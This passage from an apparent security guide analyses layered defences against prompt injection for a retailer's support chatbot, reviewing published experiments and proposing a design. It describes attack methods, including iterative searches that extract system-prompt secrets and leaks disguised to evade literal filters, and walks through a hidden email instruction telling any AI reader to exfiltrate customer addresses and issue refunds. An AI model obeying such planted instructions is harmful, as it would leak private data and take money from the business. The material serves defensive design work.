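The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of test actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and added rules after seeing failures in another. On the third collection, which dealt largely with cloud systems, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions. With that miss rate, they would let through about half of the dangerous actions that a second check missed, even if the two checks' misses were independent.

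Improving one check may not improve the whole system. Adding rules for cloud systems reduced the rule set's miss rate by a fifth, but every group of three judges included at least one that would have stopped each attack the new rules caught.

The miss rate also depends on how testers count referrals to a person. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions for human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these counted as stopped and 9.8% if they counted as missed. The retailer should use the lower figure only if somebody reviews each referral before the action goes ahead.

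### Seven safeguards and one that did most of the work

Partial correlation is enough to undo much of the benefit of a second check. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks that examine the same input. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

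When both miss 10%, a correlation of 0.3 raises the result from 1% to 3.7%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 5.5%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. Their attacking program searched for wording that would make the model comply with harmful requests. Without safeguards, it succeeded in 74% of attempts. A guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts and answers, reduced the success rate to 3%. Another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. Against this attacker, using all seven would have given a company little more protection than the guard model alone.

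The guard model did worse against a second attack program, which had a language model rewrite its own prompts and succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. A filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with an odd machine-generated ending but none of the 100 prompts written in fluent sentences. A single miss rate for a safeguard therefore means little unless the tester also describes the attacks.

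The researchers also used separate tests of the safeguards to predict how many harmful requests would get through the complete system, counting only those that had got past every safeguard. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more got through than predicted. The seven safeguards together also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, when the separate tests had predicted 60%. Ordinary customers would probably see fewer refusals, because the test included prompts chosen to reveal excessive caution. The percentages may not apply to newer models, but testing the complete system avoids this prediction error with any model.

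### Nine defences and a persistent attacker

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* compares nine arrangements of safeguards under much longer attack and reports no leaks past an output filter. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a system prompt containing an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. They turned off the model's built-in safety filters to keep them from affecting the comparison.

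The attacker was a separate system running on the same model. It sent ten prompts a round, scored the replies, and rewrote the most successful prompts for the next round. It drew new approaches from a library of more than 40 strategies. Each secret in a reply added 0.30 to the score, the chatbot's assigned name added 0.10, and each copied run of seven or more words from the system prompt added 0.05. A score of 0.9 counted as critical.

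| Defence | How it works | First critical leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model has only its original system prompt | Round 9 |
| Input filter | Pattern rules and a language model screen each message | Round 39 |
| Security instructions | The prompt forbids revealing credentials | Round 49 |
| Delimiters | Tags mark the user's text as data | Round 84 |
| Stated hierarchy | The prompt ranks its own rules above the user's | Round 247 |
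| Sandwich | Security rules appear at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| Output filter | Program code blocks replies containing text from the system prompt | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these defences | The five defences above and the output filter run together | None in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | The same combination without the final check | None in 500 rounds |

Six runs of the output filter, three by itself and three with the other defences, produced no recorded leaks. The reported total is 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000. Even with 15,000, zero leaks would put the true leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence, if the attacks were independent. An attacker with a 0.02% chance per attempt would still have an 18% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

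However, the filter and the scoring both checked only for exact text from the system prompt. If the model had spelled a secret backwards, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have recorded no leak. The attacker also used those scores to choose which prompts to develop, so its search did not favor prompts that produced disguised leaks.

The paper acknowledges that encoded or paraphrased leaks could escape both checks, so its result shows only that the filter stopped plain copies of the secrets. In the earlier experiment, reordering characters defeated a literal match, so an attacker rewarded for disguising secrets would quite likely have found disguises that worked.

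Removing the filter from the full combination allowed 23 recorded leaks in 5,000 attacks. The highest score was 0.10, and a whole secret would have scored at least 0.30, so none of the 23 replies contained a complete secret in plain text. They revealed only the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions.

This result supports layering more than the paper's emphasis on the output filter suggests. The five other defences each failed within 277 rounds when used alone, but together they prevented any recorded leak of a complete secret for 500 rounds. The researchers report only one run of this combination, and the scoring would have missed disguised leaks here too, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

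Most of the paper's authors work for Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's product. That gives them an interest in finding that defences fail without thorough testing. The paper describes its scoring in enough detail for readers to find the limits. The advice to keep secrets out of prompts doesn't depend on the scoring, because a chatbot can't reveal a credential it never receives.

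### ChannelGuard and the input gate

An experiment with a different goal found that the input check provided most of the protection. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one model plans a task, three others work on parts of it, and another combines their answers. They placed checks, or gates, at six stages where text passes between the user, the models, their tools and stored memory.

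Each gate turns every sentence into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of 20 known attack phrases. If the highest similarity score is at least 0.60, the gate blocks the text. If the score is between 0.42 and 0.60, the gate keeps only the first two sentences. Below 0.42, it lets the whole text through. The check takes about five milliseconds and doesn't call a large language model.

The researchers planted instructions to print a harmless marker and counted an attack as successful if the marker appeared in the final answer. They tested instructions planted in the user's message on 30 questions with each model. On two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, they removed one gate at a time to measure each gate's contribution.

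| Gates in use | Attacks that succeeded on Qwen | Attacks that succeeded on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 77% |
| All | 3% | 10% |
| All except the input gate | 73% | 77% |
| All except any one other gate | 3% | 10% |

With GPT-5 behind Microsoft's filter, the gates reduced successful attacks from 33% to 17%, but 30 questions were too few to rule out chance.

The input gate mattered most in the removal test partly because all the attacks arrived in the user's message. The researchers didn't repeat the test with other attacks. In a separate analysis of all their attack types on the open models, the input gate blocked about 10% of attack runs. The gate for tool results blocked 57%, apparently including attacks in stored memory, and the two together blocked 68%. The ranking of the gates can therefore reverse depending on where the attacks enter.

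The number of attacks a gate blocks can also overstate how much protection it adds. The tool gate stopped all 30 attacks hidden in tool results on each of five models. But without any gates, only two of those attacks succeeded on Qwen and none on the other four models. The gate therefore prevented at most two successes in 150 attacks.

A gate like ChannelGuard may still be worth keeping because it runs in the company's own software and stays in place when the company changes its model or provider. Without ChannelGuard, Microsoft's filter stopped 54 of 90 tool and memory attacks on GPT-5, and the model resisted the rest. Hossain and colleagues call this borrowed safety because the company can lose it when it makes such a change.

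A fixed phrase list gave little protection against reworded attacks. When the same request used unfamiliar words, it succeeded in 67% of attempts on GPT-5 with or without the gates. The gates reduced the success rate from 63% to 60% on Qwen and left it unchanged at 57% on Llama. A language model that screened the input stopped all the reworded attacks on Qwen and Llama, but 43% still succeeded on GPT-5.

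The defence also partly overlaps with the test. Three of the 20 phrases contain the marker that the researchers used to identify a successful attack, and one of these three caused more blocks than any other phrase. When the researchers replaced the marker with random text in tool and memory attacks, the gates still blocked nearly all of these attacks on the open models. They did not report the same test for attacks in the user's message, where the input gate had its largest effect.

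### Why the rankings differ

The two experiments asked the safeguards to prevent different things.

| | Nine-defence experiment | ChannelGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Reveal secrets from the system prompt | Make the system follow a planted instruction |
| Persistence | Prompts improve over as many as 500 rounds | Prepared attacks, including reworded versions |
| Sign of success | Exact text from the system prompt | A marker in the final answer |
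| Most effective check | Output filter | Input gate, for attacks in the user's message |

An output filter can search for known secrets, but an attacker could plant an instruction to do almost anything, so the company usually has no fixed string to search for. A filter that searched for ChannelGuard's marker would have had a perfect score, but it would not have stopped an instruction to issue a refund.

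Input checks performed differently in the two experiments because the attacks were different. In the nine-defence experiment, the attacker kept changing its wording and got past the input filter sooner than it got past any other defence. ChannelGuard's input gate worked well against prepared attacks but failed when the researchers reworded them, so it would probably have struggled against the attacker in the nine-defence experiment too.

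Neither ranking shows which layer best protects the retailer's money. Both experiments measured text in the chatbot's answers, but an unauthorised refund happens when the payment code accepts a tool call. To assess that risk, the retailer should test what the payment code does once the model is following the attacker's instructions.

### Judging the question and answer together

Separate input and output checks can both miss an attack because neither has enough context. An attacker may scatter a request through a long message so that it looks harmless, or have the model answer in code words that make sense only when read with the question. The customer's question about bleach and vinegar raised the same problem, although the customer was not an attacker.

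In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared an older pair of separate classifiers with a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the question. They report that human testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per query in the system with the joint classifier, which used about 50% more computing than the pair.

The improvement is plausible but uncertain. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the newer one. If both systems were equally strong and the queries independent, a result at least this favourable to the newer one would occur about a quarter of the time. The two systems also protected different models, although the researchers don't think this affected the comparison much.

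A later version used less compute by running a lightweight check on every exchange and sending only about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The lightweight check reads the protected model's internal activity, while the larger classifier reads the text. Their scores were less closely related than those of two text classifiers, and combining them worked better than using either alone. This agrees with Yang's finding that a second check helps more when it works differently from the first.

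A company that rents a model usually can't read the model's internal activity, so it would depend on the provider for any check that uses it. The company can still send the question and answer together to its own classifier. The tests covered requests for dangerous technical information, so the retailer would need to find out whether checking the question and answer together also catches false refund terms.

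### Testing with an attacker that adapts

Fixed tests overestimate protection because they measure only how well a safeguard handles existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks and defeated most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. Most of the 12 were originally reported to stop almost every attack.

Short tests can also mislead. In the nine-defence experiment, when security rules were placed at both ends of the prompt, the leak rate was only 0.4% in the first 25 rounds, and no complete secret leaked. By round 277, the rate had reached 3.8% and the attacker had obtained a critical leak. The scores usually stayed close to zero for many rounds and then jumped, so a good early result did not predict how long a defence would last.

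In its own tests, the retailer can let testers read each refusal and adapt their attacks. They should attack the complete chatbot first, then remove one safeguard at a time and attack again. Replaying the old attacks shows which ones the missing safeguard had stopped. Testers also need to try new attacks, because an attacker may choose a different approach once a safeguard is gone.

For each attack, testers should record every check that would have caught it, as well as which one acted first. Otherwise they will credit an early filter with stopping attacks that later controls would also have stopped, and they won't notice if two later checks always miss the same cases. They also need to count an attack as successful when it causes harm, such as money leaving the account or private data reaching an outsider in any form. Testers who search only for an exact secret can repeat the blind spot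 in the nine-defence experiment.

If none of *n* independent attack attempts succeeds, the retailer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. It would need around 3,000 attempts without a success to support a claim that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds. Even then, the claim would cover only attacks like those in the test. The retailer should repeat the test when it changes the model, gives the chatbot a new tool or opens another channel.

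## A layered design for one deployment

No test can cover every attack, so the retailer should begin with safeguards that work even when an attack goes unrecognised. It first decides what the chatbot can reach and do, and then how the software establishes who is speaking. It then turns to the conversation history and source labels, and after those to the checks on answers and their display. Prompt wording and classifiers come last because an attacker can get past them with the right words. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make a similar distinction between deterministic controls and those that depend on a model's robustness, and observe that defences built for a single point rarely combine well.

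### Capabilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that an agent should not have at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it find the data and send it out. The third is easy to overlook, because loading an image or offering a link to click is enough. Willison says vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the route the data takes out. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security.

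The trifecta is about stolen data, but a planted instruction could also issue a refund. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers actions too. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

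An agent that needs all three should act only if a person approves its actions or the developer provides another reliable check. A new session starts with an empty context, so text planted in the old session is gone.

The retailer's channels need different treatment:

| Channel | A | B | C | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, anonymous | Visitor's messages, reviews | None | Replies | Provides no account tools |
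| Website, signed in | Customer's messages | That customer's orders | Replies, refunds up to £30 | Checks every refund in code |
| Email | Anything a stranger sends | The sender's orders | Replies, refunds | Has staff approve replies about orders and all refunds |
| Staff Slack | Customers' emails and tickets | Many customers' orders | Refunds, ticket changes | Disables those actions once the model has read a customer's text |

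The signed-in website has all three properties. Asking Dana to confirm her refund protects her from an instruction planted by someone else, but a dishonest customer would confirm his own false claim. The retailer therefore relies on refund code that checks the order, the amount and the original card.

In Slack, the chatbot can read a ticket and look up the order, but then loses access to tools that can change anything. Meta describes a similar one-way switch, in which an agent reads the internet first, then loses the ability to communicate externally before it accesses internal systems. To issue a refund afterwards, a staff member starts a new session or uses the ordinary refund screen.

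### The rule applied to email

The email chatbot reads strangers' messages, looks up orders, and can send replies and refunds. The personal email assistant in Meta's example could avoid the first of these by reading only messages from trusted senders. A support inbox can't do that, because it exists to receive messages from people the shop doesn't know.

The retailer can remove the second property for simple questions. A model sorts each email by whether the answer depends on an order. If it doesn't, as with questions about opening hours or the returns policy, a chatbot without access to orders replies automatically. If it does, another chatbot looks up the order, drafts a reply and proposes any refund. To control the third property, a member of staff approves both the reply and the refund before anything leaves the company.

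A planted instruction might make the sorting model choose the wrong group, but a wrong choice in either direction doesn't expose an order. The automatic chatbot has no order data, and the other chatbot can't send anything itself.

If 100 emails a day need an order lookup and each approval takes 90 seconds, staff spend two and a half hours a day on approvals. The retailer could later automate simple delivery updates, since Meta's rule allows an agent to write to trusted recipients. Code would send each update only to the customer's email address on file, using only that customer's orders. Refunds would still need staff approval.

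Approving a chatbot's messages before they are sent doesn't make it safe to give the chatbot broad access to data. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, discusses an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Approval limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent may already have read a sensitive record, and approval doesn't stop disclosure by another route. The retailer's email chatbot should therefore never receive another customer's order.

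The guide also suggests working out the worst thing an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. A £30 limit on each refund is not enough, because an attacker could take £30,000 if they triggered refunds on 1,000 orders. The retailer therefore allows one automatic refund per order and £1,000 a day in total, and requires staff approval beyond that. An attacker could still use up the allowance and make honest customers wait, but could not take more than £1,000 a day through the chatbot.

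### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Limits on tools don't specify how a model should read a hostile email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The table applies these designs to the retailer.

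| Pattern | Use at the retailer | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Send a link to the customer's last order | Trigger the wrong item on the list |
| Plan then execute: the model fixes its steps before reading outside text | Staff ask for a summary of a ticket | Change the content of the summary |
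| Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Count how many reviewers call a kettle noisy | Change one reviewer's answer |
| Dual LLM: a model without tools reads the text, and another uses the result without seeing it | Extract an order number from an email | Supply a false order number |
| Code then execute: the model writes a program that handles the outside text | Unusual staff requests | Change the data the program handles |
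| Context minimisation: the software removes the customer's words once they have served their purpose | Write an answer from the order record alone | Influence the first lookup |

Having the model plan before it reads doesn't help much with customer email, because the email is the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern doesn't stop injections in the user's own message. The retailer's developer can write the plan instead. For each email about an order, a model without tools returns a request type from a fixed list and an order number in the correct format. Program code looks up the order, and a second model drafts the reply from the request type and the order record. The second model never reads the email, so a hidden instruction can reach it only as a request type or an order number.

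The disadvantage is that the reply is impersonal. If Dana mentions that the kettle was a wedding present, the draft can't acknowledge it, but the staff member who approves the reply can read her email and add a sentence about it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their patterns to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which has much the same jobs. They first consider a classifier that decides whether a message is about furniture. This is easy to exploit, because a customer can put a furniture question and an unrelated request in one message, which the classifier judges as a whole. They then consider comparing each message with a list of requests that the developer has judged safe. Manipulating the comparison can then trigger only requests on the list, but a customer with an unforeseen question gets no answer. The retailer can send those customers to staff.

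### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, is meant to provide similar protection for a much wider range of tasks. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. As the program runs, the software labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it, and checks a written policy before every tool call. The policy could therefore allow data from a stranger's email to fill in part of a reply but not to determine who receives the reply.

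Independent tests all show that this approach stops attacks, but their results differ on how much useful work the agent can still do. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code for CaMeL and a rival defence, Progent, and ran both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while using tools.

| System | Attacks that succeeded, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
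|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 (30%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 (61%) |
| Progent | 24 | 59 (61%) |

SecureClaw's developers ran this comparison, and adapting a rival system can make it perform worse than it should. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on the same benchmark, but their reference for it leads to an unrelated paper. Setup also affects performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, explains that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's result before seeing one, so it needs a description of each result's format. Without these descriptions, the system completed too few tasks to be useful. The paper describes writing them as a modest, one-time job.

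*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the system completed far fewer tasks. Without the policies, separating the two models did little to stop those attacks. The paper reports that its own system, Randori, achieves near-perfect security without this drop in completed tasks, which would be a considerable advance if others confirm it.

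Some requests defeat this approach. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a document, the document legitimately determines who gets the money, so a fake bill works as well as a real one. *The LLMbda Calculus* finds the same kind of case unresolved in four separately developed systems and suggests that tracking where data came from can't fix it. An email asking the retailer to send a refund to a new bank account raises the same problem. The retailer already knows that the account number came from the email, so it needs stronger proof of identity.

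Other criticisms also apply to a public chatbot. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL trusts the user's first message and doesn't inspect the final answer. The retailer can't trust that message, since the customer may be the attacker. Tallam and Miller also estimate that reading ten emails with the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds. *CaMeLoT* (2026) objects that CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time, which makes it hard to state a rule about a series of actions. The retailer's limit on total daily refunds is such a rule, so the refund code keeps the running total in its own database.

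A general system like CaMeL makes more sense for an assistant whose users may ask for almost anything. The retailer's chatbot has perhaps half a dozen jobs, so its developer can write a fixed plan for each. This follows Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who advise building agents for particular applications and combining several patterns, because they doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can be reliably safe.

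### The complete set of safeguards

The next table lists the retailer's safeguards from the strongest guarantee to the weakest. "Mixed" means program code enforces one part and a model or a person decides another.

| Safeguard | Point protected | Failure addressed | Type | Cost to users | What still protects the customer if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limits in code | Actions | Large or repeated refunds | Deterministic | Larger refunds take longer | Payment records let staff find and reverse errors |
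| Different tools for each channel | Actions | Private data, hostile text and outside actions meeting in one session | Deterministic | Fewer services by email | Account checks and refund limits |
| Permissions from the verified account | Channel | One customer seeing another's orders | Deterministic | Customers must sign in | Refunds go only to the original card |
| Fresh approval for sensitive changes | Channel | A stolen session or mailbox | Mixed | An extra step | A delay and a notice to the old contact details |
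| History on the server | Channel | Forged messages and labels | Deterministic | None | Refund code checks the order record |
| Separate document stores and source labels | Prompt | Instructions planted in reviews or emails | Mixed | Less use of reviews | Action tools are off when the model reads them |
| Approved templates for money and policy | Output | Invented promises | Mixed | Stiffer wording | The grounding check |
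| Grounding check | Output | Claims that contradict company policy | Model-reliant | A short delay | Staff correct the error and compensate the customer |
| Plain-text transcripts, no remote images, links from a fixed list | Output | Code in a browser, or data in a web address | Deterministic | Plainer messages | The browser's content rules and hidden session cookies |
| Staff approval of email replies and refunds | Actions, output | Harm that depends on context | Mixed | Slower replies | Refund limits, and lookups restricted to one account |
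| System prompt wording | Prompt | Off-topic or careless answers | Model-reliant | Some needless refusals | All the code-enforced limits |
| Input filter | Prompt | Familiar attacks | Model-reliant | Some honest messages go to staff | All the code-enforced limits |

The lower a safeguard is in the table, the more it depends on a model or an employee making the right choice. The lower ones are still useful, because a good system prompt prevents many ordinary mistakes and a filter reduces the number of attacks that reach staff. But the retailer should be able to turn off both without exposing another customer's orders or allowing unlimited refunds.

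If a shop's own documents contain no product reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider planted instructions unlikely, because the company can probably trace any attack to an employee. For collections too large to check by hand, they suggest scanning for injections. The retailer can scan each document as it enters the document store, which adds no delay for customers.

### A planted instruction in a customer's email

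Suppose someone with an ordinary customer account emails about a cracked lid. The message contains a hidden instruction for any AI that reads it to collect other customers' addresses, send them to an outside website and issue several refunds.

The mail server confirms the sender's domain, and the software links the message to his account. These checks don't stop the attack, because he really is a customer. The input filter may flag the email, but the retailer assumes it won't. The model without tools then reads the hidden instruction and may try to follow it, but it can return only a request type and an order number, so the attack normally stops here.

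The table shows what happens if that step or a later one is missing. Each row assumes that the safeguards above it have failed.

| Missing safeguard | What the attacker gains | What stops him next |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted output from the model that reads the email | His instruction reaches a model that can request tools | Lookups return only his own orders |
| Account check in the lookup tool | Other customers' addresses enter the draft | A person has to approve the reply |
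| Staff approval | The reply goes out | Code sends it to his address on file without images or working links |
| Fixed recipient | He can send the data to anyone | Nothing, for the addresses in that reply |

The fixed recipient is little help by then, because the attacker owns the address on file and can read the stolen data. The account check therefore matters most for confidentiality, and the retailer should test it most thoroughly. Refund limits don't protect the addresses, but they cap the loss if the instruction also triggers refunds.

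The email can cause trouble again if a manager asks in Slack for a summary of the ticket. The copy in the ticket is still labeled as outside text, so the software removes the refund and ticket-editing tools from that session. Without the label, the hidden instruction would reach a model acting with a manager's permissions. The refund code would still enforce its limits, but an altered ticket might mislead the next employee who read it.

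### An invented refund promise

Dana asks on the website whether she can return her kettle after six weeks. The model writes that she has 60 days and will get £60 back, although the policy allows 30 days and the kettle cost £24.

No instruction has been planted, so source labels and injection filters don't help. The refund code would reject a £60 payment, but it can't stop Dana from reading the promise. Meta says its rule does not sufficiently protect against hallucinations or misinformation in an agent's answers, so a chatbot could follow the rule fully and still misinform a customer about refunds, as Air Canada's did.

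The approved template for returns prevents the promise because it takes the 30-day limit from the policy record. Code also holds back any answer that contains a sum of money or a number of days, unless it came from a template. This rule misses a sentence such as "we'll give you everything back", which contains neither.

If the template is missing or the model doesn't use it, the grounding check should catch the error. That check is the last technical safeguard, so if it fails too, Dana will see the false statement. The retailer then has to find the error in its logs, correct it and decide how to compensate her. After *Moffatt*, it would be sensible to honour a small mistaken promise without arguing.

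A customer may also try to talk the chatbot into making a promise. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to make it offer a large discount. They propose turning the request into a database query and removing the customer's words before a model writes the answer. The same method would make it much harder to talk the retailer's chatbot into promising a 60-day return period.

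### The limits of human approval

This design relies on staff approval in several places, but reviewers may approve requests without reading them closely. Meta lists this among the ways its rule can fail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that even an attentive reviewer can miss data that an attacker has hidden in invisible characters.

The retailer can make some of these failures less likely. Program code removes invisible characters before the reviewer opens a draft, and the approval screen takes the amount, order and recipient from company records. OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. A request such as "Refund £24 to the card ending 4417 for order 8812" gives the reviewer details to check that "Allow refund tool?" leaves out.

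The number of approval requests also matters. Tallam and Miller propose three levels of risk. Reading public information needs only a basic check, a change within the user's own environment needs a light confirmation if it depends on untrusted data, and sending email or money needs full checks and stronger approval. They expect this to reduce the number of approval requests, but they don't test it on CaMeL. The retailer could test its reviewers by occasionally adding a harmless false request, such as a refund for an order that doesn't exist, and recording how often they approve one. If they approve many, the retailer needs fewer requests or more staff.

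Some decisions shouldn't go to a reviewer. A reviewer can't tell from a polite email whether its writer owns the account, so the software has to verify ownership first. A reviewer also shouldn't be able to override the daily limit with the same button that approves an ordinary £10 refund.

### Testing whole chains

The retailer needs tests that follow a message through the whole system, because testing each safeguard separately would not show whether a source label survives from an email to a ticket and then to a Slack summary. Testers send an email containing a harmless marker to a copy of the system, open the resulting ticket, ask for a summary and export the weekly report. At each stage they check the label, the available tools, any outside web requests and the final state of the test accounts. They then repeat the test with each safeguard switched off in turn.

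New tools that are reasonable alone can be dangerous in combination. Suppose the retailer adds one tool that sends a replacement kettle to the address on file and another that changes the address. An impostor who can use both could have a kettle sent to their own address. Four channels and five tools make 20 combinations. A sixth tool adds four more, plus five new pairs of tools to test on every channel that offers both. Keeping powerful tools off most channels reduces both the risk and the testing.

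A tool can also change without the retailer adding anything. OpenAI warns that an update may add the ability to write to a connection that could previously only read from another service. It recommends blocking the new ability until its owner has reviewed it. The retailer can list each tool's permitted actions in code, so that any action not on the list fails by default.

### Monitoring and switching off a channel

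For each action, the log should record who asked, which agent acted, what it tried to do and to whom, which rule or person allowed it, and what changed. OpenAI recommends this kind of record and advises against indiscriminately collecting full content, which may create privacy obligations. The retailer can keep the action records for longer than the customers' messages.

The log has to separate blocked requests from completed ones. Fifty blocked requests for other customers' orders suggest somebody is probing the chatbot, while one completed lookup is a data leak. The retailer can set alerts for both, and for a sudden rise in refunds, an unfamiliar recipient, or an answer about money that didn't come from a template. The last alert would probably produce many false alarms at first, but each would show the developer a question that needs a template.

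When something goes wrong, staff should be able to disable email refunds while leaving email drafting on, or close the email channel while the website keeps working. The separate secret for each channel makes this possible. While the email channel is closed, incoming messages go to the ordinary support queue so that customers still get an answer.

OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and cancelling its access are separate jobs. A stopped agent may leave behind a valid token that another service can use, and cancelling a token doesn't stop work already in progress. The retailer's switch should therefore stop new tasks, cancel running ones, revoke the channel's credentials and hold any refunds awaiting payment. Staff should practise using the switch before launch, preferably while the developer who built it is away.

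### CivicShield and experience from live services

Patil's CivicShield, a proposed defence for government chatbots, has seven layers. Like the retailer's design, it starts by limiting what the chatbot can access. Each session carries a token listing the databases and tools it may use, and nothing said in the conversation can extend that list. Later layers compare answers from different models and pass risky cases to people.

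Patil simulated only four layers of this system, all of them detectors and all in simplified form. The simulation left out the access tokens, the comparison of models and the human reviewers. The 72.9% detection rate counts every attack that was flagged, but only 29.3% of attacks were blocked. The other 43.6% would continue to the chatbot under closer monitoring, which might stop them, but the simulation didn't cover that step.

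The 2.9% false positive rate is an average over 720 harmless tests, and all the wrongly blocked ones came from the 150 conversations with several turns, where the rate was 14%. Patil deliberately included security-related questions in 40% of those conversations, so ordinary customers would probably be blocked less often. Even so, support chats usually have several turns, so 14% is the more relevant figure for the retailer.

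Patil also multiplies assumed failure rates for four of the layers, including 5% for human reviewers, and estimates that a gradual attack over several turns would get past all four only 0.045% of the time. Assuming a strong correlation between the layers' failures raises the estimate to 8.2%, and Patil says that both estimates need testing. Patil then sent 30 of the undetected attacks to a real model, TinyLlama, which complied with 26. This gives an estimate that 23.5% of all the attacks would succeed, but it treats every flagged message as stopped. A stronger model would probably refuse more of the undetected attacks.

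New York City's MyCity chatbot, a live government service that Patil describes, failed without any attacker. It advised businesses to break laws on housing discrimination and employment, and the service later closed. Patil also cites a test of 11 language models on 22,066 questions from the British public, in which the models tried to answer nearly everything and made errors about welfare eligibility and tax deadlines. CivicShield's simulation measured the detection of hostile messages, so it does not show how many such errors the full system would catch.

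This is a reason for the retailer to build the policy templates before buying a second injection filter, and to launch gradually. OpenAI advises giving a new agent a narrow purpose and expanding its abilities as more evidence shows that the limits work. The chatbot could spend its first month drafting answers for staff, who would record every correction. The retailer could then automate the kinds of answer that needed almost no correction, starting with those that involve neither money nor personal data.
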